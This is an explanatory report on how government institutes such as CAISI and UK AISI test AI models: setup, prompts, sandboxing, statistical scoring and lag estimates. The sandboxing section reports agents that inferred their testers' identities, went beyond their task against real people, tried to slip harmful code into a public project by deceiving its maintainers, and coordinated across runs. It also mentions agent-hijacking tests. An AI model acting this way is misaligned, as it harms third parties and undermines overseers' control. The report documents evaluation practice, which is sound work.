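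Part 3 of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the best-known report from these tests, examined whether the software works equally well across demographic groups. NIST ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. It counted false positives, where the software matches two different people, and false negatives, where it fails to match two images of the same person. NIST found that accuracy differed between demographic groups for most of the algorithms. According to FedScoop's summary, the algorithms misidentified people of colour more than white people, and women more than men.

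Patrick Grother, the report's main author, warned that it is usually wrong to make statements about all the algorithms together. A buyer therefore needed the result for a particular product, which NIST could supply because it had tested every developer's algorithms on the same images. Only the mugshots came with a record of the person's race, which limited what NIST could compare directly.

The programme continues as the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a miss rate of 0.15% for one of the leading algorithms, from the Japanese company NEC.

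Language models are harder to test this way. A face recognition algorithm does one job and is small enough for a vendor to hand over, but testers usually have to send their questions to outside servers to query a closed language model. They don't have this problem with open-weight models, which they can run themselves.

### How CAISI ran GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai released the model. CAISI downloaded the model's parameters from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It did not use the model through Z.ai's service or any other company's. CAISI warns that tests of those services could produce different results, especially for security and safeguards, because a company can add filters around a model.

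Z.ai offers the model with each parameter stored in 16 bits or compressed to 8 bits, which takes about half the memory but may lose some accuracy. CAISI next chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers. It also followed Z.ai's recommendations for the other settings, including how much text the model can hold at once, how randomly it chooses words and how long it reasons before answering.

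A mistake in any of these settings could make a capable model score poorly. CAISI therefore reran two benchmarks for which Z.ai had published scores, one of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics, and reproduced the developer's results. This was good evidence that the model was running properly and that the compression had done little harm. It was weaker evidence that Z.ai's scores reflected real ability, because a model trained on the questions would score equally well wherever it was run.

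CAISI had less control over the OpenAI and Anthropic models it used for comparison, which it queried through cloud services. For the capability tests, it used versions without the usual external filters but left in place the refusals that the developers had trained into the models. For the safeguards tests, it used closed models with the same protections that the public gets.

For benchmarks that require an agent, CAISI used the ReAct scaffold that comes with Inspect, AISI's free testing software. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model reasons about the task, uses a tool such as a command line, reads the result and decides what to do next. Using the same loop for every model makes the comparison fair in one sense, but a developer may have built a scaffold that suits its own model better.

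An agent can keep going round this loop for a very long time, so the tester has to set a limit. CAISI counts weighted tokens. Each token that the model writes counts in full. Each token of unique input, which is text that CAISI counts only once, adds 23% of a token. Total input counts the same text every time the model reads it, at 2% per token. Suppose an agent uses the following amounts while it repairs a piece of software:

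| Type of token | Number used | Weight | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 200,000 | 100% | 200,000 |
| Unique input | 300,000 | 23% | 69,000 |
| Total input | 10,000,000 | 2% | 200,000 |
| Sum | | | 469,000 |

Total input is so large because the agent rereads the record of its work at every step. An average of 250,000 tokens per step adds up to 10 million over 40 steps. The weights are consistent with the cost of running a model, since writing new text takes more computing than reading, and a server can reuse much of its earlier processing when the agent rereads the same text.

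CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens for each problem on SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark of real software repairs, so this agent is still 31,000 below the limit. But if the record of its work is now 500,000 tokens long, each further step uses at least 10,000 weighted tokens, so the agent can take at most three more. A model that writes at length reaches the limit sooner than a terse one, even if the two are equally good at repairing software. CAISI doubled the limit to a million for two harder benchmarks.

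The scoring was automatic. On SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI ran the repaired software through a set of checks and reported the percentage it passed. On PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI wrote, models rewrite a program in a different programming language, and hidden checks measure how much of the new version works. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It gives partial credit for 16 signs of progress and limits the agent to 300 messages instead of limiting its tokens. CAISI then combined each model's capability scores into one estimate using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together.

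### The order of work

NIST's draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, sets out a general procedure for such tests and draws on CAISI's experience with American developers. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The international network was still citing the draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since.

In the draft, evaluators first define their objectives and choose benchmarks, then implement and run the tests, and finally analyse and report the results. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers the first two stages in more detail.

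Under the network's guide, an evaluator chooses a benchmark and then designs a protocol that covers everything from the wording of prompts to the scoring of answers. The evaluator next adjusts prompts, tools and settings so that the test shows what the model can do, a step called elicitation. After writing the code, the evaluator tries it on a few questions and runs the full test only when these trials work. The guide also describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators agree on their experiments and draft the report before they get the model. This makes it harder to choose a flattering or alarming analysis afterwards.

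During the test, evaluators should log everything the model read, wrote and did, along with its version, the company serving it and every setting. The logs can reveal faults that an average score hides, such as a model losing marks because it misread an instruction or put correct answers in the wrong format. The guide recommends reading transcripts, particularly from failed runs and odd results, and repeating parts of the test if evaluators find a fault. It also recommends putting each question to the model more than once, since a model's answers can vary even when its randomness setting is zero.

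The guide recommends that testers compare some early results with scores published by the developer or others and investigate any large gap, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Testers need to do this whether their score is higher or lower. If they search for faults only when their score is lower than the developer's, they will correct errors that lowered the model's score but keep those that raised it, and their results will drift towards the developer's. Preregistration offers some protection because testers can decide in advance which checks they will make regardless of the score.

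### One prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each?

The most difficult choice in the protocol is whether to give every model the same prompt. Suppose the institute that tested Wren, the imaginary model from Alder, compares it with a rival called Heron and tries two prompts:

| | Wren | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 60% | 70% |
| Prompt B | 75% | 72% |

Heron scores ten points higher than Wren if both models get prompt A, but Wren scores three points higher if both get prompt B or if each gets the prompt that works best for it. An institute that had written only prompt A would have reported a clear win for Heron.

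Using the same prompt for every model takes less work, keeps the conditions the same and gives the tester fewer chances to favour one model, even by accident. But the prompt may happen to suit one model, in which case part of the difference in scores comes from the wording. Finding the best prompt for each model brings the results closer to what the models can do, but it also makes them depend on how hard the tester tried. The comparison is unequal if, for example, a team spends a week on one model and an afternoon on another.

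The network's guide separates scoring answers from obtaining them. Scoring should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, and how strictly to standardise them depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. An agency that wants to know whether a model could help build a weapon should look for the best prompt, because an attacker would. A buyer who plans to use one standard prompt across a department learns more from testing with that prompt.

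AITE standardizes its prompts. Its quantum dot and public safety tests use one fixed prompt, and in the genomics test only the list of variants changes from image to image. CAISI only partly standardized its tests of GLM-5.2. It used a common scaffold and budget for the agent tests, but ran the model with the settings recommended by its developer, Z.ai. For the mathematics benchmarks, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

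If testers try 50 prompts on the same questions and report the highest score, some of that score is luck, because one prompt will happen to fit those particular questions. The guide calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the benchmark into three sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% of the benchmark for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score, used only once.

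On Alder's benchmark of 200 problems, that leaves 40 to 60 for the final score, so that score is less precise than one based on all 200. The guide presents these percentages as a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark can spare more questions for the final test.

CAISI follows the same principle when it tests whether attackers can hijack an agent. It tries 31 publicly known attacks against each model on a development set and picks the one that works best for each combination of goal and hiding place (an email, a calendar event or a document). It then measures the chosen attacks' success on a separate test set. This tests each model against the known attacks that work best on it, as real attackers might, and the separate test set keeps the selection from inflating the measured success rate.

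### Keeping the model inside the test

Tests of agents have to keep the developer away from the questions and the scoring, and also protect everyone else from the model. A model in AITE can only return text, and face recognition software only compares faces, but an agent can run programs and may be able to reach other computers. Testers therefore run agents in a sandbox, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* defines as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behaviour. Inside it, an agent can use its tools but has limited access to outside systems.

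A sandbox can leak information to an agent even if the agent never escapes. AISI reported in April 2026 that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite measures to prevent this. The leak could affect the test result as well as the institute's privacy, because an agent may behave differently when it detects that it is in a government laboratory than when its task appears to be ordinary work.

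A more serious incident followed in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which seven models attempted challenges on two simulated computer networks. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations. The worst was an attempt to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. One maintainer spotted the code and rejected it, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

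AISI had left the connection open on purpose, so the agents had not broken out of the sandbox, but they used the connection in ways that nobody had planned for. The legal news service Out-Law, citing the institute's technical report, notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge. The error explains only part of what happened, because agents in other runs had everything they needed and still went beyond the task.

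Of the 19 actions AISI counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, about one in five, included at least one such action. This rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort. AISI also can't be sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

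The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Even if every message had been harmless, the success rate would be hard to interpret because agents in some runs used work left by others. Proper isolation protects the public and also gives each run the same starting point.

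AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and stopped the runs within about an hour. It had no live monitoring designed for this test. The institute now plans to add such monitoring, tighten network controls, check that tasks can be solved in the intended way, and require staff to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. In an update on 1 October, it said some of its security work was unfinished.

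Cutting off internet access completely would be simpler, but it would make some tests less informative. An agent that can't download an ordinary tool may fail at a task that a real attacker with the same model would complete, leading the agency to underestimate the danger. Testers can install common tools in advance or allow connections only to approved sites, although each restriction makes the test slightly less realistic.

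Another option is to simulate the outside world too. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the same type of attack in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The simulations put no real software project at risk, and the institute could repeat them as often as it liked. The drawback is some doubt about realism. The network's guide warns that models may change their behaviour when they detect signs of a test, and that a model can detect these signs without mentioning them.

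## How are many results turned into one score, and how certain is it?

Every test score is an estimate, because another set of similar questions, or another run on the same ones, would produce a slightly different number. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science benchmark it also used to check its set-up, the model answered 91.4% of the 198 questions correctly. The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage then gives

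√(0.914 × 0.086 / 198) = 0.020,

or 2.0 points, which matches the figure in CAISI's table. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. An interval of about two standard errors on either side, here 87.5% to 95.3%, will contain the true value in roughly 95% of such tests.

GPT-5.5, a closed model from OpenAI, scored 95.5% on the same questions, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The gap of 4.1 points has a standard error of its own, √(2.0² + 1.5²) = 2.5, so the gap is only 1.6 standard errors wide and chance could explain it. (A comparison of the two models' answers question by question would usually be more precise.)

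A tester needs four times as many questions to halve a score's error. The formula also gives misleading errors at the top of the scale. CAISI's table gives GPT-5.5 a score of 100.0 ± 0.0 on OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of 30 school mathematics problems. Despite the zero, the model might still fail some problems of this kind, because a model that could solve only 90.5% of them would get all 30 right about one time in 20.

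### These questions, or questions like them

The formula treats the 198 questions as a random sample from a larger set. Whether that is right depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in it. Staff from CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory worked on the report, which is also known as NIST AI 800-3.

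Suppose one model always solves the same 181 of the 198 questions and always fails the other 17. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 91.4%, because a second run would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain by 2.0 points, since a new set of questions might contain more of the kind it fails. Suppose a second model has a 91.4% chance of solving each question. After one run, its benchmark and generalized accuracy are both uncertain by 2.0 points. Averaging five runs cuts both uncertainties to 0.9 points.

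For n questions and m runs of each, the squared standard error of generalized accuracy is

B/n + W/(n × m),

where B is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and W is the average variance between runs of the same question. For benchmark accuracy, the first term drops out. Extra runs shrink only the second term, so they can't make up for a shortage of questions.

According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the simple formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, and valid but wider than necessary for generalized accuracy. The choice between the two measures can change a ranking, because two models may differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark but not on similar questions in general.

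Someone choosing a model for scientific work will usually care about generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the larger set of questions that the benchmark samples, but it is hard to decide what that larger set contains. GPQA Diamond includes only questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. A score on it therefore applies, at best, to other questions that would pass the same filter, and few questions that come up in a laboratory have been filtered this way.

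Keller and colleagues recommend a generalised linear mixed model as a way to estimate generalized accuracy more precisely. In its simplest form, it assumes that

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the model + easiness of the question,

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the easiness of each question is a random draw from a bell curve. The software estimates all the abilities and the spread of the bell curve together. The researchers tried the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. It gave much the same accuracies as simple averaging, with narrower intervals.

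The method also shows differences between questions that an average hides. GPQA Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with which questions were hard for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, reading simple tables and spotting invalid arguments. Their results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question, but more between questions, than their results on the argument task. Writing more questions is therefore the better way to improve the estimate for the table task, while repeated runs would help more with the argument task.

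The method gets narrower intervals by making extra assumptions. If the difficulties don't follow a bell curve, for example, the interval may be narrow but wrong. NIST points out that the method offers some ways to check its assumptions, and that a failed check can reveal a badly designed benchmark.

### Putting models and tasks on one scale

CAISI combines results from different benchmarks using an equation closely related to this one. A plain average of percentages would be misleading, because a five-point gain may be trivial on one test and very hard to achieve on another. It would also require results for every model on every test.

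CAISI's method comes from item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed to compare students and exam questions. It uses the simplest version, the one-parameter model. Each AI model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Rearranging the formula gives the odds of success:

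p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ).

When two models, A and B, attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds is

e^(θA − δ) / e^(θB − δ) = e^(θA − θB).

The task's difficulty cancels out, so under this model a given gap in ability multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task.

CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points correspond to ten times the odds, which makes the ratio 10^(gap/400). One unit of θ is about 174 points. CAISI calls its scores "IRT-estimated Elo" after the chess rating system, which uses the same convention. Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding 500 points to every model and every task would leave all the predictions unchanged. A model at 1,260 therefore isn't 58% more capable than one at 800.

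Software finds the scores by searching for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce a table of results, which in CAISI's case covers 35 models. Tasks that only strong models solve get high difficulties, and solving them raises a model's estimated ability. Once the difficulties are estimated, a model doesn't have to attempt every task. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, on only a sample of the 285 hacking puzzles in its CTF-Archive-Diamond benchmark and used IRT to estimate that it would score 32% on all of them.

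### What a gap of 460 points means

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and scored it at 800 ± 28, compared with 1260 ± 28 for GPT-5.5. The ± here marks a 95% interval, but in the July table of benchmark results it marks one standard error, which is about half as wide.

CAISI publishes the scores but not the following calculations, which are the author's own. The gap is 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task should be 10^(460/400), or about 14, times DeepSeek's. Combining the two errors gives a gap of 460 ± 40, or between 11 and 18 times the odds. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time, its odds are 4 to 1. Dividing 4 by 14.1 gives DeepSeek odds of 0.28 to 1, which is a success rate of 22%. The same gap looks very different on easier and harder tasks:

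| GPT-5.5 solves | DeepSeek V4 Pro should solve |
|---|---|
| 99% | 88% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 80% | 22% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 20% | 2% |

CAISI's own benchmark results don't show a ratio anywhere near 14. The last column below is again the author's calculation:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 70.5% | 32% | 5.1 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 78.0% | 43.8% | 4.5 |
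| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 98.7% | 95.7% | 3.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 95.5% | 90.4% | 2.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 81.0% | 73.6% | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79.0% | 73.5% | 1.4 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96.4% | 96.4% | 1.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97.1% | Cannot be calculated |

This is partly because a benchmark score averages over easy and hard tasks. Suppose GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the tasks in the easy half of a benchmark and 20% of those in the hard half. If its odds of solving each task are 14 times DeepSeek's, DeepSeek solves 88% of the easy tasks and 2% of the hard ones. The average scores are 59.5% for GPT-5.5 and about 45% for DeepSeek, and the odds ratio calculated from those averages is only 1.8.

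Medical statisticians call this effect non-collapsibility. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) gives an example in which a treatment multiplies the odds by 5 in each of two groups of patients, but by only 4.1 after the groups are averaged. *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) proves that the averaged effect is always weaker on the log-odds scale. According to *Rothman diagrams* (2023), the reduction is large when the true ratio is far from 1 and the groups differ widely in risk.

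Averaging can plausibly explain the ratio on the hacking puzzles. If task difficulties follow a bell curve, a true ratio of 14 would shrink to 5 when their standard deviation is roughly 350 points. Averaging doesn't explain the result on SWE-Bench Verified, where the standard deviation would have to be about 1,800 points, more than three times the distance between GPT-5.5 and the much weaker GPT-5.4 mini. Nearly every task would have to be trivial for both models or hopeless for both. Averaging also can't shrink a ratio all the way to 1, as on PUMaC, although chance could explain the remaining difference on a test of 55 problems.

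More likely, the statistical model fits the results imperfectly. DeepSeek V4 Pro seems to be far behind GPT-5.5 at hacking and abstract puzzles but close to it at repairing software and answering science questions, so a single gap can't describe both comparisons. A smaller problem is that PortBench gives partial credit, while the formula covers only success and failure. CAISI has not explained how it handled this. The factor of 14 is best read as a summary of the fitted scale, and the individual benchmarks are more useful to a buyer with a particular job in mind.

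Small gaps between scores are even harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46, which is 51 points below DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the gap is √(28² + 46²) = 54 points. The interval then runs from −3 to 105, which just includes zero, so the scores don't establish which model is better. CAISI also treats the two as similar and used GPT-5.4 mini as its reference for comparing costs.

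### From points to months

Few officials know what 460 points means, so CAISI also expresses the gap in months. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, because it scored similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

CAISI's charts also include a trend line for each country. For the July report, CAISI counted a model as part of a country's frontier if its estimated ability was higher than that of every earlier model from that country. It then fitted a straight line to the frontier models' scores and release dates, starting with OpenAI's o1. A model's lag is the horizontal distance from its point on the chart to the American line:

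lag in months = (height of the American line on the release date − the model's score) / points gained per month.

CAISI does not publish the slope, so the rough estimate here is this report's own, based on CAISI's scores. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, American models gained 460 points in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or about 58 a month. At that rate, a 28-point error in a score equals only about two weeks of progress.

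The pace varied widely, however. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about two months before DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 999. Scores rose by about 33 points a month from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, and by about 130 a month from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5. A developer starting at 800 would need 14 months to reach GPT-5.5's score at the first pace and less than four at the second. "Eight months behind" describes when American models reached DeepSeek's level, so it can't be used to predict when a Chinese model will reach GPT-5.5's.

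AISI arrived at its cyber lag of four to seven months without a combined scale. For each open model, it found the closed model with the most similar success rate and counted the months between the two releases. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, which each model could attempt five times. The other is a group of simulated networks, including one that takes 32 steps to attack and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. Together with CAISI's results, they give several lags for the same model, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026:

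| Tests | Most similar American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber only | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

The two institutes agree closely on cyber skills when the tasks are short. The longer attack produces a larger lag, but UK AISI considers it weaker evidence because there are fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. The results also don't show whether a model that stalls partway lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

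### Is there one ability to measure?

A single score makes most sense if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, and they do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the figure was 79.4%.

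These percentages are less reassuring than they look. A sample that runs from weak models to strong ones will produce a large general factor almost automatically, because newer and bigger models are better at nearly everything. Governments mostly want to compare models near the top, where the remaining variation matters more. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a factor that accounted for 90% of the variation across five benchmarks, but almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge. The main analysis included only 19 models, so neither number is very reliable.

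In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks to one scale. They looked for results that a single ability score predicted badly. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted at repairing software and worse on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. The researchers took this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things, and they accept that no single number fully captures what a model can do.

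A single score would be much harder to defend for safety tests. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, two of whom work at AISI, studied up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variation between models. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so averaging the two kinds of test would partly cancel out the differences between models. CAISI avoids this by reporting its safeguards results separately.

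The one-parameter model also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption on their eight safety benchmarks and rejected it for all of them. Epoch AI's public index gives each benchmark its own slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two equally difficult benchmarks with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A ten-point gap on Epoch's scale multiplies the odds by 2.2 on the first and by 8.2 on the second. If CAISI's tasks vary as much, its rule that 400 points mean ten times the odds can be true only on average.

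CAISI chose the simpler statistical model because it is simple and predicts results well. CAISI's small sample also supports that choice, because each extra parameter has to be estimated from the results of only 35 AI models, whereas a human exam might have thousands of candidates. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their much larger group of AI models in half, the 25 questions on one benchmark that looked sharpest in one half kept only 28% of their sharpness in the other. Adding mild assumptions about plausible values raised that to 68%.

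*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examined item response theory under 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. It found that the methods fast enough for large benchmarks can produce unreliable rankings when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly spread. Both situations are common in AI testing, where several models in a sample may come from the same company.

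### Weights and choice of tests

In its May evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, and to each benchmark within a subject. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning in the results, so it may have counted for as much as all the mathematics tests together. There is no neutral way to set these weights, since a bank worried about hackers would give cyber skills most of the weight and a chemistry department would give them hardly any. The choice can change how far behind a model appears to be. In the table of lags, GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall but only four months behind in cyber skills.

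The choice of benchmarks can matter even more. On the tests that DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind instead of eight. CAISI limited its own freedom to choose by committing to its suite before seeing the results. But the suite also changes over time, so a model's score can change between reports even if the model stays the same. The May fit used 16 benchmarks. By July there were 15, which no longer included ARC-AGI-2 but did include a new addition, ExploitBench, the test of turning software flaws into attacks.

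An extreme case came later in July, when the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases Kimi K3's combined cyber score entirely on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the other models' scores draw on more tests. The institutes therefore gave Kimi K3 a wider interval. This accounts for the small number of tasks, but it may not account for the possibility that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at this one type of hacking.

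Intervals leave out some kinds of error. In the same assessment, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, whereas CAISI had reported 21.4% two weeks earlier, with a standard error of 0.9. The institutes do not explain the difference, which is almost three standard errors and more likely due to a change in the set-up than to chance.

Replacing an old test with a new one also makes scores harder to compare, because only results from models that took both can show how the two scales relate. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined how scores changed when the research organisation METR revised its measure of how long a task AI models can complete. For the seven models with results on both versions, a doubling on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one, so the revision stretched the scale as well as shifting it.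 Costa estimates that detecting a stretch of 10% would take 23 to 31 shared models in the two cases he studied. He cites CAISI's fixing of the scaffold and token budget as good practice, but those controls don't remove the need for shared models when the benchmarks change.

### Is the trend really straight?

CAISI surrounds each trend line with a 95% confidence band. The band shows which straight lines are compatible with the data, but not whether a straight line is the right shape. CAISI also chose to begin with o1 because that was when leading models started to reason at length before answering. An earlier start could give a different slope.

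Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a deeper objection to reading anything into the shape of the line, arguing that nobody has a scale on which one more point always means the same improvement, as one more degree does for temperature. In IRT, the sizes of the gaps come from the S-shaped curve that turns ability into a chance of success. The curve makes going from 27% to 50% worth one unit and going from 50% to 88% worth two. Other curves can fit the results about as well but would space the models differently. Lewis adds that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so steady progress on the chart may partly reflect how they choose new tests.

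Lewis concedes that changing the curve would leave the broad picture much the same, and that the order of the models is fairly trustworthy. That order is enough to measure a lag by matching a model to an earlier one and counting the months between their releases. If DeepSeek V4 Pro matches GPT-5, stretching the scale without reordering the models will change neither the match nor the eight months between their releases. A lag read from a trend line could change, because stretching the scale can bend the line. The matching method, which AISI uses, is therefore safer, provided that the report names the tests on which the two models matched.

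## How far do government results differ from developers' own?

Developers and governments usually get similar scores when they run the same public benchmark on the same model. They disagree much more about how good the model is overall, because that depends on which benchmarks they count. Most published comparisons come from CAISI, and nearly all of them concern open-weight models from Chinese companies, so there is very little evidence on how American developers' figures would compare with government results.

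### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The clearest disagreement is over DeepSeek V4 Pro, because CAISI compared DeepSeek's results with its own in its May 2026 report on the model. Based on DeepSeek's results, the model looked about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old, but CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's benchmark scores, so DeepSeek may have judged the gap differently.

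If DeepSeek's scores gave a fair picture, V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 should do about equally well on CAISI's tests. On most of them, they did:

| Benchmark | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% | 87% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Yes | 74% | 72% | 79% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% | 90% |
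| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 94% | 99% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% | 73% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 32% (estimated) | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% | No result |

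V4 Pro averages 88% on the first six benchmarks and Opus 4.6 averages 87%, but on the last three they average 41% and 56%. CAISI's results are therefore consistent with DeepSeek's account on six of the nine benchmarks. Almost all the disagreement comes from the other three, none of which DeepSeek had included in its technical report.

The three tests also carry a disproportionate share of the weight, because CAISI weights its five subjects equally and two of the three are the only tests in their subjects. Based on the table, the hacking puzzles and the abstract puzzles each carry a fifth of the weight, and PortBench carries a tenth. Together that is half, but the exact share may differ because the full calculation also uses older benchmarks. On the resulting scale, Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task are about three times as high.

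CAISI and DeepSeek seem to agree on individual scores. CAISI reran GPQA Diamond to check its set-up and reproduced DeepSeek's published result. It warns that, for every model it tests, its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), scaffold and token budget differ from theirs. Nothing in the evaluation suggests that DeepSeek misreported a score, though it did report a selection of tests that made its model look good, intentionally or not.

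British results also point to a lag of more than two months, at least in hacking. On its 70 narrow cyber tasks, UK AISI found V4 Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models for cyber work even when new. The institute thinks it may have slightly underestimated open-weight models, because it made no special effort to tune its set-up for them.

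### Was CAISI's comparison fair to DeepSeek?

Two of the three tests that hurt DeepSeek are private, so outsiders can't check them. This objection is strongest for PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. In May, CAISI promised an in-depth description of it, but the July report on GLM-5.2 contains only a short one. The ARC-AGI-2 questions belong to the ARC Prize Foundation, which could also rerun them. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, and anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model on it. An outside run would be useful because CAISI tried V4 Pro on only some of the puzzles and estimated the rest.

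CAISI could also have picked tests on which it expected DeepSeek to do badly. CAISI says it committed to the whole suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks based on results. DeepSeek, by contrast, could decide what to publish after seeing its scores. But CAISI doesn't point to any dated public record of its commitment, so outsiders have to rely on its statement.

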